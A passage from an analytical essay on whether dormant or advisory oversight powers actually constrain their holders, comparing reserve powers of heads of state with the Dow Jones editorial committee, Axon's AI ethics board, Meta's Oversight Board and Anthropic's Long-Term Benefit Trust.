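| Belgium | A declaration by parliament, then an election, then a vote by the new parliament | Unchanged |
| Denmark | Votes before and after an election, then a referendum in which at least 40 per cent of all registered voters say yes | Unchanged, but with a new rule on confidence votes beside it |
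| Australia | A referendum with a majority nationally and in most states | Unchanged |
| Canada (since 1982) | Agreement of the federal parliament and all ten provinces | Unchanged |

Danish politicians know how risky a constitutional referendum can be. In 1953 their new constitution needed the support of 45 per cent of eligible voters. They combined it with a popular change that let a woman inherit the throne, but only 45.76 per cent voted for it. Christensen calculates that it would have failed if 19,000 supporters had stayed at home. Few governments would take that risk to delete a power that no monarch is expected to use.

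A power that remains in the constitutional text can have practical effects even when the monarch no longer has discretion over its use. In 1998 the Danish social affairs ministry forgot to obtain the queen's signature on a pensions law within the 30 days allowed. Ministers and several parties accepted that the law had lapsed, and parliament had to consider it again. Helle Krunke, who describes the episode in Hazell and colleagues, points out the awkward implication that a monarch may be obliged to sign a law yet able to stop it by not signing.

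Using a power becomes unthinkable mostly because of shared expectations, much like the focal points that Schelling studied. Danish politicians expect one another to resist a king who dismisses a majority government, so a king who considers it expects to lose. Each decade without a dismissal strengthens everyone's confidence that the others would resist. In 1920 this expectation was only nineteen years old, and Christian may have doubted it, but nobody could after his defeat.

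Other institutions may also take over the head of state's role in checking the government. In 2019 the Queen approved a five-week suspension of the British parliament on Boris Johnson's advice, and the Supreme Court annulled it. British prime ministers who want a long suspension must now worry more about judges than about the monarch.

A separate dispute is whether disuse can also extinguish the legal right. In American constitutional law, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Two Edges of Tradition* criticises what it calls "use it or lose it" reasoning, under which a government loses a power by not exercising it for a long time. *Against Constitution by Convention* likewise objects to letting politicians amend a constitution through their own habits. If these criticisms are right, dormant powers remain legally available, and people who rely on their disuse may be surprised, as Whitlam was.

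### Does long disuse mean that a power works?

Defenders of reserve powers see long disuse as a sign that the powers work. They argue that politicians stay within the limits to avoid drawing the head of state into a dispute, so the powers never have to be used. Mostyn takes roughly this view when she describes the reserve powers as existing "in the interest of stability".

There is some evidence that a dormant power can influence events without being formally used. In 1980 the British government prepared to advise the Queen to refuse assent to a New South Wales bill, and the state let the bill lapse to avoid a formal refusal. In 1993 the Danish prime minister, Poul Schlüter, wanted to retire in favour of another Conservative. The palace reminded him that the majority in parliament had shifted, and a Social Democrat took office instead. Neither case produced a formal veto. But the threat in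 1980 came from British ministers rather than from the Queen herself, and in 1993 the parliamentary majority could have removed a Conservative successor by itself.

Denmark also has a newer power that has been used only once, successfully. Since 1953, a third of the members of parliament have been able to demand a referendum on most bills that parliament has passed. The opposition did so in 1963, and voters rejected all four land bills put to them. The lack of use since then is consistent with two explanations. Governments may well have avoided unpopular bills for fear of another defeat. Christensen also reports the view of a former foreign minister, who thought that opposition parties preferred to save a good issue for the next election.

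Cases in which a politician is strongly tempted to do what reserve powers are meant to prevent show more about whether those powers deter than quiet decades do. Hazell wrote in 2016 that it was hard to imagine the British monarch's last-resort powers ever being needed, but after the Brexit disputes of 2019 he called that judgement complacent. Johnson's suspension of parliament, like Harper's in 2008, suggests that a prime minister under enough pressure will gamble that the head of state will comply. If the powers had been deterring such conduct, they stopped doing so under that pressure.

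The answer may also depend on how the same right is used. A Danish monarch who dismissed a government with a majority would almost certainly fail, as Christian did. Krunke thinks a monarch who dismissed a prime minister for clinging to office after losing a confidence vote would probably have the support of parliament and the public, because the dismissal would enforce parliament's decision. Guichon was in a similar position in British Columbia, where a majority was ready to govern. By contrast, none of the recent refusals of assent that Hazell and colleagues discuss was meant to protect the constitution. Baudouin and Henri followed their consciences against an elected majority, which left them with few allies.

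Kerr had the Senate on his side when he dismissed a government that had a majority in the lower house, and voters endorsed the result a month later. Australians who think the lower house alone decides who governs regard the dismissal as a breach of the constitution, while those who think a government must also obtain supply from the Senate regard it as enforcing the constitution. As long as they disagree, a future governor-general cannot be sure how much support a second dismissal would have.

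## Oversight councils: Dow Jones, Axon and Meta

Companies give oversight councils much narrower powers than the four heads of state had, but expect them to act fairly regularly. Politicians expected the heads of state not to use their broad legal powers. A committee at Dow Jones could reject a change of editor at The Wall Street Journal. Axon's ethics board could only advise the company on the police technology it sells. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual Facebook and Instagram posts, but can only advise it on its content rules.

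### Dow Jones: an editor who resigned

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007. The Bancroft family, which had controlled Dow Jones for a century, would sell only if a special committee protected the paper's editorial independence. The committee's agreement with the two companies gave its five independent members the right to approve or reject the appointment and removal of the paper's managing editor, its editorial page editor and the top editor of Dow Jones's newswires.

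On paper, this committee was much stronger than the independent board of Ben & Jerry's. Its decisions were final and binding, and it could enforce them in court in its own name. The company had to pay for the committee's lawyers and investigators. Only fellow members could remove a member, and any change to the committee's powers needed the consent of at least four out of five members.

The agreement also covered attempts by an owner to push an editor out without dismissing him. "Removal" included any large change in pay, duties or place of work that could amount to constructive termination, which means making a job so much worse that leaving it counts in law as a dismissal. But it had no clause about an editor who resigned.

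Marcus Brauchli resigned as managing editor in April 2008, after 11 months in the job. Earlier that month, the Journal's new publisher, Robert Thomson, and Dow Jones's chief executive, Les Hinton, had told him that they would prefer to choose their own editor, according to a magazine report relayed by Talking Biz News (2008). Murdoch phoned the committee's members with the news on 21 April. Brauchli stayed on as an adviser to News Corporation, where his tasks included exploring a business news channel in Asia.

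A week later, the committee protested in public. CJR's *WSJ committee Must Prove Its Mettle* (2008), by the press critic Dean Starkman, quotes the committee's complaint that learning of the matter afterwards "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". The committee added that there was no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli. He replied that he had not thought he had to tell them about a voluntary resignation, but he regretted that they had learned of it so late.

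The committee might have had a legal case. A professor of media law told the magazine that there were questions about whether Brauchli had really left voluntarily, and CJR's *The WSJ‘s Little Committee That Failed…* (2008) argued that the committee's powers were broader than people assumed. But Brauchli would have been the main witness, and he had just described his resignation as voluntary. Even if the committee had won, a court was unlikely to make him return to a job he had agreed to leave. The committee could protect an editor who wanted to stay, so News Corporation bypassed it by persuading Brauchli to leave, probably at little cost. CJR's *WSJ‘s Committee of the Absurd* (2008) reports that he received compensation.

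The committee still had to approve a successor, a more useful power because it could withhold its consent. Its members promised to use this power fully. But on 20 May Dow Jones announced, with their approval, that the new managing editor would be Thomson, one of the two men who had told Brauchli they wanted someone else in the job. The committee called Thomson an "excellent choice" but the process "unacceptable", according to the marketing publisher WARC. It had concluded that editorial integrity played no part in Brauchli's departure, and Hinton apologised. In a report quoted by Talking Biz News, the committee weighed Thomson's record of independence at The Times of London against "the single recent episode".

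That judgement may have been sound, since the committee existed to protect the paper's journalism and had found no interference with it. But News Corporation got both the vacancy and the editor it wanted, and the committee gave up its best opportunity to penalise News Corporation for bypassing it. The committee could have rejected Thomson because of his part in the affair while accepting almost anyone else.

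In return, or at least at about the same time, the committee obtained a stronger legal right than it had before its first failure. News Corporation agreed to give timely notice of possible changes and to seek approval before taking any step that might lead to the removal of a top editor. The protection would also cover the people who did these jobs, whatever their titles.

Starkman thought the amendments missed the main problem, because the agreement relied on editors to bring their disputes with the owner to the committee, and Thomson, who went on holiday with Murdoch, would never do so. The chairman, Thomas Bray, said anybody could approach the committee, but Starkman wanted a formal, confidential way for reporters to complain.

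The committee later showed some independence but little willingness to investigate. In July 2011, after journalists at one of Murdoch's British newspapers had hacked people's phones, it said it had found no wrongdoing at the Journal. *Special committee defends Wall Street Journal* (2011) reports that it also criticised the paper for covering the scandal slowly and interviewing Murdoch too gently. Bray said the committee had made no independent inquiry and was "not a police force" (Roush, 2011, *Panel says no evidence of wrongdoing at Dow Jones*). Two American senators wrote to the committee that they were surprised, and noted that Hinton had run Murdoch's British newspapers while the hacking went on (Senate Commerce Committee, *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*).

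The next change of editor went very differently from the one in 2008. According to the Dow Jones Special Committee (2012), Thomson told its members early that he wanted Gerard Baker to succeed him. They spent several weeks talking to senior journalists, interviewed Baker and approved him unanimously. Both top appointments at the Journal still require the committee's consent. Bray recently retired after 18 years as chairman, the committee announced.

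News Corporation therefore followed the procedure once the loophole was gone. But the committee is not known to have rejected a candidate, and Baker, who had also worked at The Times of London, was easy to accept. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company now avoids candidates the committee would reject or has never wanted to appoint one.

### Axon: advisers who left together

Axon makes Tasers and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. For about four years it took advice on artificial intelligence from an ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board had no veto, but it had some influence. In 2019 it persuaded Axon to keep facial recognition off its cameras. According to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), Axon also withdrew a tool that collected data from social media.

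Axon then asked the board to assess a Taser-armed drone that police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school* describes more than a year of deliberation. All the members could see why officers might want to use less force from a distance, and those with police experience recalled deaths that such a drone might have prevented. But many feared that it would lead police to use force more often, and doubted that all of the country's 18,000 police agencies would use it responsibly.

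In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial. Because Axon was free to ignore this advice, the members also set out the controls a responsible trial would need and began work on a public report.

A few weeks later, gunmen attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones for schools and other public buildings, where surveillance cameras would help to direct them. The board had never studied this use. Its chair, the law professor Barry Friedman, later said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the members, which the board's operating principles required (The Markup, *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

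Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon announced a pause the same day. One of the nine, the community organiser Mecole Jordan-McBride, had voted for the original trial. Some members evidently left over Smith's behaviour or the new plan for schools, not because they opposed every armed drone. Smith said it was unfortunate that they had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

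The campaign group Open MIC says Axon restarted the project within months of pausing it. By January 2023 Smith was discussing drones at a company conference, though Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea and far from being a product. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A shareholder proposal to stop the work won only 13.67 per cent of the vote, according to the investor network PRI.

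TBPN Digest's *Axon president Josh Isner on AI-powered policing* (2025) summarises an October 2025 interview in which Isner was still describing armed drones that would wait on school roofs and fly to a gunman, with police deciding whether to fire. Axon's ordinary drone business has also grown. Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026) reports that Axon announced a $1.2 billion deal in November 2026 to become the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada. A company with a large network of police drones would find it easier to add a weapon later.

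Axon also replaced its advisers. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which reviews a limited number of products a year. Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice-presidents led it. A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports had disappeared. In its latest annual report, Axon (2026) says the council gives its directors insight and helps with product reviews.

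The old board's best-known success has also been partly reversed. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called this early field research and said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019. That may be true, and the old board might have accepted a trial if it had seen good evidence. Friedman complained that Axon had not published its evaluations. The old board could have asked to see them and told the public what it found.

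### When resignation works

Axon's council members got a pause within hours by resigning in public, after more than a year of deliberation and a formal vote had failed to restrain Smith. But Axon gave up little by pausing. Friedman pointed out that the company was at least a couple of years from having a drone to sell, so it could stop talking about it for a few months without losing a customer. Axon's revenue rose from $1.19 billion in 2022 to $2.78 billion in 2025.

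By resigning, the members lost their access to Axon's plans. They had seen those plans before the public did and could warn legislators and competitors about them. They still published their report on Taser drones in January 2023, but they no longer had inside knowledge of what Axon did next.

A council's threat to resign is weaker than it looks because the council can resign only once. Suppose the toy maker has an advisory council whose resignation would cause a scandal costing the company $3 million. Each year, the council advises against one toy that would earn $1 million. For any single toy, ignoring the advice would earn the company $1 million and lose it $3 million. But once the council has gone, nobody can resign over next year's toy. If the council would otherwise have stopped one toy a year for five years, letting it resign earns the company $5 million, which is more than the scandal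 costs. A company can therefore benefit from losing a council that restrains it a great deal.

This calculation changes if the company has to replace the council with an equally demanding one, perhaps because customers or regulators insist. Axon faced no such requirement. Its customers are police agencies, and the board's members had spent years trying to convince the company that its real customer was the community those agencies serve.

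Mass resignation is most useful when a decision is imminent and hard to reverse, and when someone with more power is ready to act on what the members reveal. It also helps if the company needs those particular people. For example, a hospital might refuse to buy a device after the doctors who had vouched for its safety resigned. Resigning makes less sense over an early plan that the company can shelve and quietly revive, unless the members think their presence is already misleading the public. Axon's members had some reason to think so, because Smith had not waited for their advice this time, whereas before he had at least heard it before rejecting it. If they had stayed, he could have gone on presenting Axon as a company with an independent ethics board.

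Members of a body with binding powers can also resign, but then they leave those powers to whoever remains. The last independent directors of Ben & Jerry's did this when they refused to sign Magnum's code of conduct.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, designed its Oversight Board to make many small decisions. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. The board's ruling on a post is binding unless carrying it out would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, and Meta must respond publicly but may refuse them.

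The board's money comes through a separate trust, to which Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back what it has given or dismiss a member because of a ruling. But the money will eventually run out, and the board will then depend on Meta for more.

The Oversight Board's first large test came within months of its first decisions. Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and asked the board to review the decision. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It left the penalty to Facebook, giving the company six months to set one that was clear and proportionate. In June Facebook settled on two years from the original date. Trump got his accounts back in early 2023.

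Facebook also agreed to carry out 15 of the board's 19 recommendations in full. The ruling worked, though it demanded fairly little of the company. Facebook had asked for the review and could still choose the penalty. It had also declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions about the case.

The board asked more of Meta in the case of Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia. In a speech streamed on his Facebook page in January 2023, he threatened to have opponents beaten. Meta judged the video newsworthy and left it up. In June the board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending his Facebook and Instagram accounts for six months. Cambodia's government responded by barring the board's members from the country. Meta took down the video, as it had to, but in August it refused to suspend the accounts, saying that doing so would be inconsistent with its policies.

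In January 2025, without first consulting its Oversight Board, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board initially welcomed a new approach to fact-checking, but in April it criticised Meta for making the changes hastily and without showing that it had examined their effects on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess those effects, and Meta kept the new rules.

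The board nevertheless kept operating. In January 2026 it took up its first case about the permanent closure of an account, which matters more to most users than the loss of one post.

### Counting accepted advice

By the board's own count in 2025, Meta had either carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. The board's staff compile this figure from Meta's replies and whatever evidence the company publishes. Meta's own progress reports use different categories. The board's are stricter in one respect, because they separate changes Meta has demonstrated from those it only says it has made.

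The acceptance rate also gives every recommendation the same weight. Suppose a council makes 90 easy recommendations, such as explaining rules more clearly, and 10 that would lose the company money or political favour. If the company accepts 83 of the easy ones and none of the others, its acceptance rate is 83 per cent, even though it has refused everything it had a strong reason to refuse. A council can also raise the rate if it stops making recommendations it expects the company to reject. The figure is therefore good evidence that the board improves Meta's ordinary rules, but it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen in another case like Hun Sen's.

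For the same reason, it is hard to say whether that refusal weakened later recommendations. Meta went on accepting many of them, so the refusal did not make the board's advice worthless. But it showed that Meta would refuse a recommendation about a powerful politician when following it would hurt the company, and future board members and politicians can take that into account. This fits Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's finding that backing down does the most damage when the same kind of issue returns.

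Meta's policy changes of 2025 probably did more harm than its refusal to follow the board's advice on Hun Sen. Meta had to give public reasons for the refusal, but it rewrote its rules on hateful speech without asking the board, which could object only after users were already living under them. Smith also announced the school drones without asking Axon's advisers, and the Dow Jones committee learned of Brauchli's resignation too late to influence it. An advisory body usually has to hear about a plan early to have any chance of changing it, so the Dow Jones committee was right to make earlier notice its main request.

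### Do small rulings build authority?

A council that rules often soon gets another chance to prevail after a failure, while the holder of a rarely used veto may wait years. Meta's board published more than 50 decisions in 2023, and each gave Meta a new opportunity to comply in public. Frequent rulings also make compliance routine. Meta has staff who answer the board's questions and carry out its decisions, and it has often reversed itself as soon as the board selected a case. These reversals show that the board can deter Meta, but only over individual posts, and it hears a tiny share of the roughly 400,000 appeals it receives in a year.

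However, Meta's compliance with a small ruling is weak evidence that it would comply with a large one, because it gives up almost nothing by restoring a post. The Hun Sen decision is the clearest example. The board gave Meta a binding instruction and a much more demanding piece of advice about the same politician on the same day, and Meta followed only the instruction. Meta had complied with rulings on posts for two and a half years, but that record had not given the board's advice enough authority for Meta to follow it.

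Axon's experience supports the same conclusion. Its board had gained influence through four years of regular advice and several successes, but Smith overrode it on the project he cared about most, an armed drone that Friedman called one of Smith's "dreams".

Regular work may help a council survive more than it extends the council's reach. Meta's board has users, staff and pending cases, so people would notice if it closed. But a council that does very little can also survive if its legal position is secure. The Dow Jones committee approves an editor every few years and has survived for 18 years since its early humiliation, largely because News Corporation cannot abolish it without the consent of four of the committee's five members. Axon's board met often and did useful work, but it had no such protection, and the company replaced it within three months.

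## Anthropic: a benefit trust not yet tested by open conflict

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much more legal protection than Axon's ethics board had. The company's charter lets the trust elect most of the directors, and a separate agreement limits who can change or abolish the trust. But the trust has never openly fought the company's management, so outsiders have to judge its strength from these documents and a few uncontested decisions.

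Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and rewrote many of the surrounding rules before it sold shares to the public. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that trading began on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share. One press estimate put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Most of the trust's terms were secret until shortly before trading began. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed the agreement.

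### The trustees

The trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Since then the serving trustees have chosen new ones, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. The fifth seat has been empty since August.

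In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The original five included the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. Both had left by spring 2024, Christiano to join a US government institute and Matheny because of a possible conflict of interest. Stein-Perlman (2024) worried in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that nobody with similar expertise had replaced them. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston made a similar complaint two years later, before Stubbs joined. He thought the trustees knew a lot about foreign policy and economic disruption but less about how people might lose control of an AI system.

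Without that expertise, the trust may have little real authority over technical questions, for the reasons Aghion and Tirole give.

### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the other three directors |
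| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters |
| A | Public shareholders and the co-founders, among others | The remaining 49.9 per cent of the general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Only Class A and Class N shares carry a claim on profits. Together, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board, and Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

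A majority of the founders directs the votes of the founders' share, so any four can do so while all seven remain in the company that holds it. If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. With three left, two people could therefore control 50.1 per cent of the general votes. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could sell or give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and keep a say. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent.

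After the founders' share lapses, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This would slow a hostile buyer. The trust's share does not expire.

### The trust's majority

Accounts differ on which directors the trust chose. Fried and Reiter name four as of April 2026: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; Jay Kreps, a technology executive; and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) counts Amodei among the shareholders' directors instead and infers that the trust elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If Fried and Reiter are right, one of the trust's four directors was also an Anthropic executive.

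On either account, the trust lost its working majority when Kreps resigned in May 2026. His seat was still empty in early October, so for more than four months the board had three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even by voting together, and under the charter of the time the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could usually break a tie.

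An earlier charter had weakened the majority in another way. Some decisions needed the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61 per cent of the board, and four of seven directors is only 57 per cent. Anthropic removed this rule from its charter in September 2026, though loops suspects that an unpublished agreement still gives the investors' director some special powers.

### The seat that employees can contest

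The trust does not have complete freedom over its four seats. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that one of them has additional approval requirements. The procedure for this designated seat has several steps.

1. The trust elects someone to the seat, or removes its occupant without cause.
2. The board's nominating committee decides whether to refer the decision to employees.
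3. If it does, employees other than the founders vote with their Class E shares.
4. If they refuse, the trust has to find another candidate or keep the director it wanted to remove.

The second step gives managers some influence. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies in which one party controls the election of the board. Anthropic qualifies because the trust has that control, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its top executives, on the nominating committee, which can challenge the trust's choice.

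In a serious dispute, the trust can be sure of electing only three of the seven directors without the employees' consent. If it wanted to replace all four of its directors with people who would dismiss the chief executive, the committee could refer the designated seat to employees. If the employees sided with the chief executive, the trust's new directors would be one short of a majority.

The employee vote resembles the letter that OpenAI's staff signed in 2023, but employees risk much less by taking part. Nobody has to threaten to resign, and no rival has to offer anyone a job. That makes it easier for employees to defeat the trust, but the vote also lets the trustees learn employees' views before a crisis. If employees approved a director whom managers opposed, everyone would know that the trust had support inside the company. OpenAI's directors had no comparable way to gauge staff support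 before they acted.

### What the trust can stop

The trust has no general veto over what Anthropic builds or sells. The company states in its filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Trustees advise managers on major decisions and choose people who oversee those managers.

Before the listing, the charter also entitled the trust to advance notice of some actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares. Fried and Reiter put the notice period for certain major transactions at five days. That is enough time for the trustees to talk to their directors, but probably not to find and elect new ones.

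The trust's nearest thing to a veto comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses dangerous models. Normally the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk report is adequate and what the company may do next. But if the company wants to proceed largely because its models add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

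This power is useful because the trust can exercise it by withholding approval, without installing anyone or persuading the board. It also applies when managers will be under great pressure because a competitor has already released something similar. But its scope is narrow, since managers do not need the trust's approval if they conclude that a model is safe enough in its own right. They could therefore avoid the requirement by arguing for a release on those grounds, and the trustees would need enough technical knowledge to notice.

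The requirement also rests on a company policy, which is usually easier to change than a charter. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that Anthropic had relaxed its safety commitments. The company had previously paused work on models it might classify as dangerous, but said it would no longer do so if a competitor released a comparable or better model.

Suppose the trustees conclude that a new model is too dangerous to release, while managers consider it safe enough. Unless the report needs their approval, the trustees must persuade their four directors to stop the release. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, though employees may have a vote on one seat. The new directors must then order the chief executive to hold the model back, and dismiss him if he does not. Each step takes time and gives opponents a chance to respond. The trust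 therefore depends on having chosen suitable directors well before a dispute begins.

### Who can enforce the agreement

If somebody breaks the trust agreement, the trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can each sue. Other shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes continuously for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. That percentage excludes the founders' special share and any shares that trustees own.

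Few shareholders could ever meet this condition. Anthropic has roughly 18 billion shares. If three-quarters of them carry ordinary votes, 10 per cent of those would have cost about $115 billion at the offer price. People who bought in the offering cannot qualify before November 2027. Even together they would probably fall short, because they own at most 1.13 billion shares, or about 8 per cent of the votes on the same assumption.

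The high threshold protects trustees from investors who might sue whenever a safety decision lowers the share price. It also means hardly anyone outside the company can act if the trustees neglect their duties. The company and the founders may welcome a passive trust, and trustees are unlikely to sue themselves. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, answers to two state attorneys general.

But the trustees' own right to sue is valuable. A judge would not let the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's sue in their company's name, and Anthropic's trustees should not face that problem if the company breaks the trust agreement.

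### The override clause

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, described several ways to change the original agreement. Trustees and shareholders could amend it together. Trustees and company directors could also amend it, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent.

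The required supermajority was to rise over time. The lawyers reasoned that people would gain experience with the trust, and that a firmer commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. Anthropic did not publish the figures. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives 75 per cent as one of several thresholds that could apply before November 2025, depending on circumstances. Reports before the listing put the later figure at 85 per cent.

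Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 per cent makes an override much harder, because opponents then need only just over 15 per cent of the votes to block it. The seven founders might almost have been able to block one alone. Lichtenberg reports that each owned about 240 million ordinary shares, which together comes to roughly 10 per cent of the company. Stein-Perlman quotes a 2024 press report that Amazon and Google held no voting shares and so would not count towards the supermajority. If a third of all shares had carried no vote, the founders' 10 per cent would have given them about 15 per cent of the votes. Even with fewer non-voting shares, they would have needed only a few allies.

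If Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing is right, the listing moved the override from investors to the founders and employees acting together. The table compares this arrangement with a simple vote of 85 per cent of the voting shares.

| Group | With an 85 per cent shareholder vote | With founders and employees acting together |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders | Close to being able to block it | Can block it, but need employees to trigger it |
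| Other employees | Could help the founders to block it | Can block it, but need the founders to trigger it |
| Outside investors with votes | Needed to trigger it, and could block it with over 15 per cent | Can do neither |
| Amazon and Google | Could do neither | Can do neither |
| Trustees | Could do neither | Can do neither |

Outside investors might regain some influence if the founders could not agree and their share had to follow the Class A votes, assuming this rule applies to an override. Amazon and Google could also create new voters by selling their shares, because most Class N shares become Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

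Before these changes, Fried and Reiter expected a listing to dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for the founders to stop other investors from removing the trustees. The new share classes give investors less power over the trust than they had in 2023 and give the founders more.

### Does the threat of removal help?

Fried and Reiter think the override makes a collapse like OpenAI's much less likely. Trustees who know they can lose their positions will avoid decisions that a large majority strongly opposes, and if they go too far anyway, others can remove them. Fried and Reiter think the override mainly threatens trustees who act unreasonably. They do not expect shareholders to use it when humanity is really in danger, because most would not want to and the rest might fear public criticism or government intervention.

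They acknowledge that the same fear may make trustees do too little. They also do not claim to know why Anthropic has avoided a public crisis. The override may have helped, but so may the company's youth, the people involved, or the trust's limited powers.

Critics think this problem could defeat the purpose of the trust. Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. If it could not, it would constrain the company only when shareholders did not much mind. Anthropic has since published the agreement and taken the override away from investors, which answers part of the complaint. But a trust that can act only if founders and employees tolerate it has a similar weakness, since they might be the people it needs to restrain.

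How well the override works depends largely on whether those who hold it can recognise a sound decision. Suppose the toy maker's trustee would like to issue ten vetoes, five sound and five foolish. If her colleagues would overrule four of the foolish ones and one of the sound ones, four sound vetoes and one foolish one survive. This is roughly what Fried and Reiter expect. But if her colleagues would overrule the five most expensive vetoes, and four of those are sound, one sound veto and four foolish ones survive. This second outcome is quite possible, because the most dangerous toys may also be the most profitable.

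People who share the same goals may disagree about how dangerous an AI model is until something goes wrong. Shareholders who sincerely believe a model is safe would not feel they were endangering humanity by removing trustees who wanted to stop it. Fried and Reiter's argument is stronger when the evidence is clear enough to convince people who would lose money by accepting it.

The new arrangement may be somewhat better in this respect. Anthropic's employees can judge technical evidence more easily than most investors, and some would probably support a trustee with a strong case. The founders have also committed to giving away most of their wealth, so money may influence them less. But the employees and founders would be judging a decision to stop their own work, perhaps made because the trustees no longer trusted one of them. Many employees also have a large financial stake in the company's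 success.

Investors have lost most of the protection that Fried and Reiter valued. To remove a trustee who harmed them, investors would need founders and employees to want the same thing.

Companies that supply Anthropic with money and computing power can also pressure the trust without voting. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Anthropic might miss such a target if the trust's directors delayed a profitable model. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google also bought about $10 billion of shares around the listing, and the chip company Broadcom about $1 billion.

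The share sale gave Anthropic some protection against this pressure. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. A company with that much money can survive a delayed product more easily than one that needs new funding within weeks, though Anthropic may already have committed much of it to computing.

### What the trust has done so far

Most of what the trust has done is elect directors, and it was slow to elect a majority. Under the original timetable, it could elect three of the board's then five directors from May 2027, or as soon as Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026 alone, so the trust had this right by then at the latest. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's directors had become a majority until 14 April, when Narasimhan joined. Kreps left the board less than six weeks later.

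The trustees also reportedly advised Anthropic on the limited release of one of its models. This is closer to the work the company created the trust to do. But managers may already have favoured a limited release, and they were free to reject the advice. The episode would reveal more about the trust if the trustees had persuaded managers to drop a planned full release.

None of these events required the trust to overcome serious resistance. If the founders were happy to have Narasimhan, a weak trust could have elected him as easily as a strong one. The lack of open conflict so far is as consistent with timid trustees as with cautious managers. To show outsiders whether its power would hold, the trust would have to remove a director whom managers wanted to keep, or refuse a risk report on which an important release depended. Outsiders would then need to see whether the founders and employees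 used their override.

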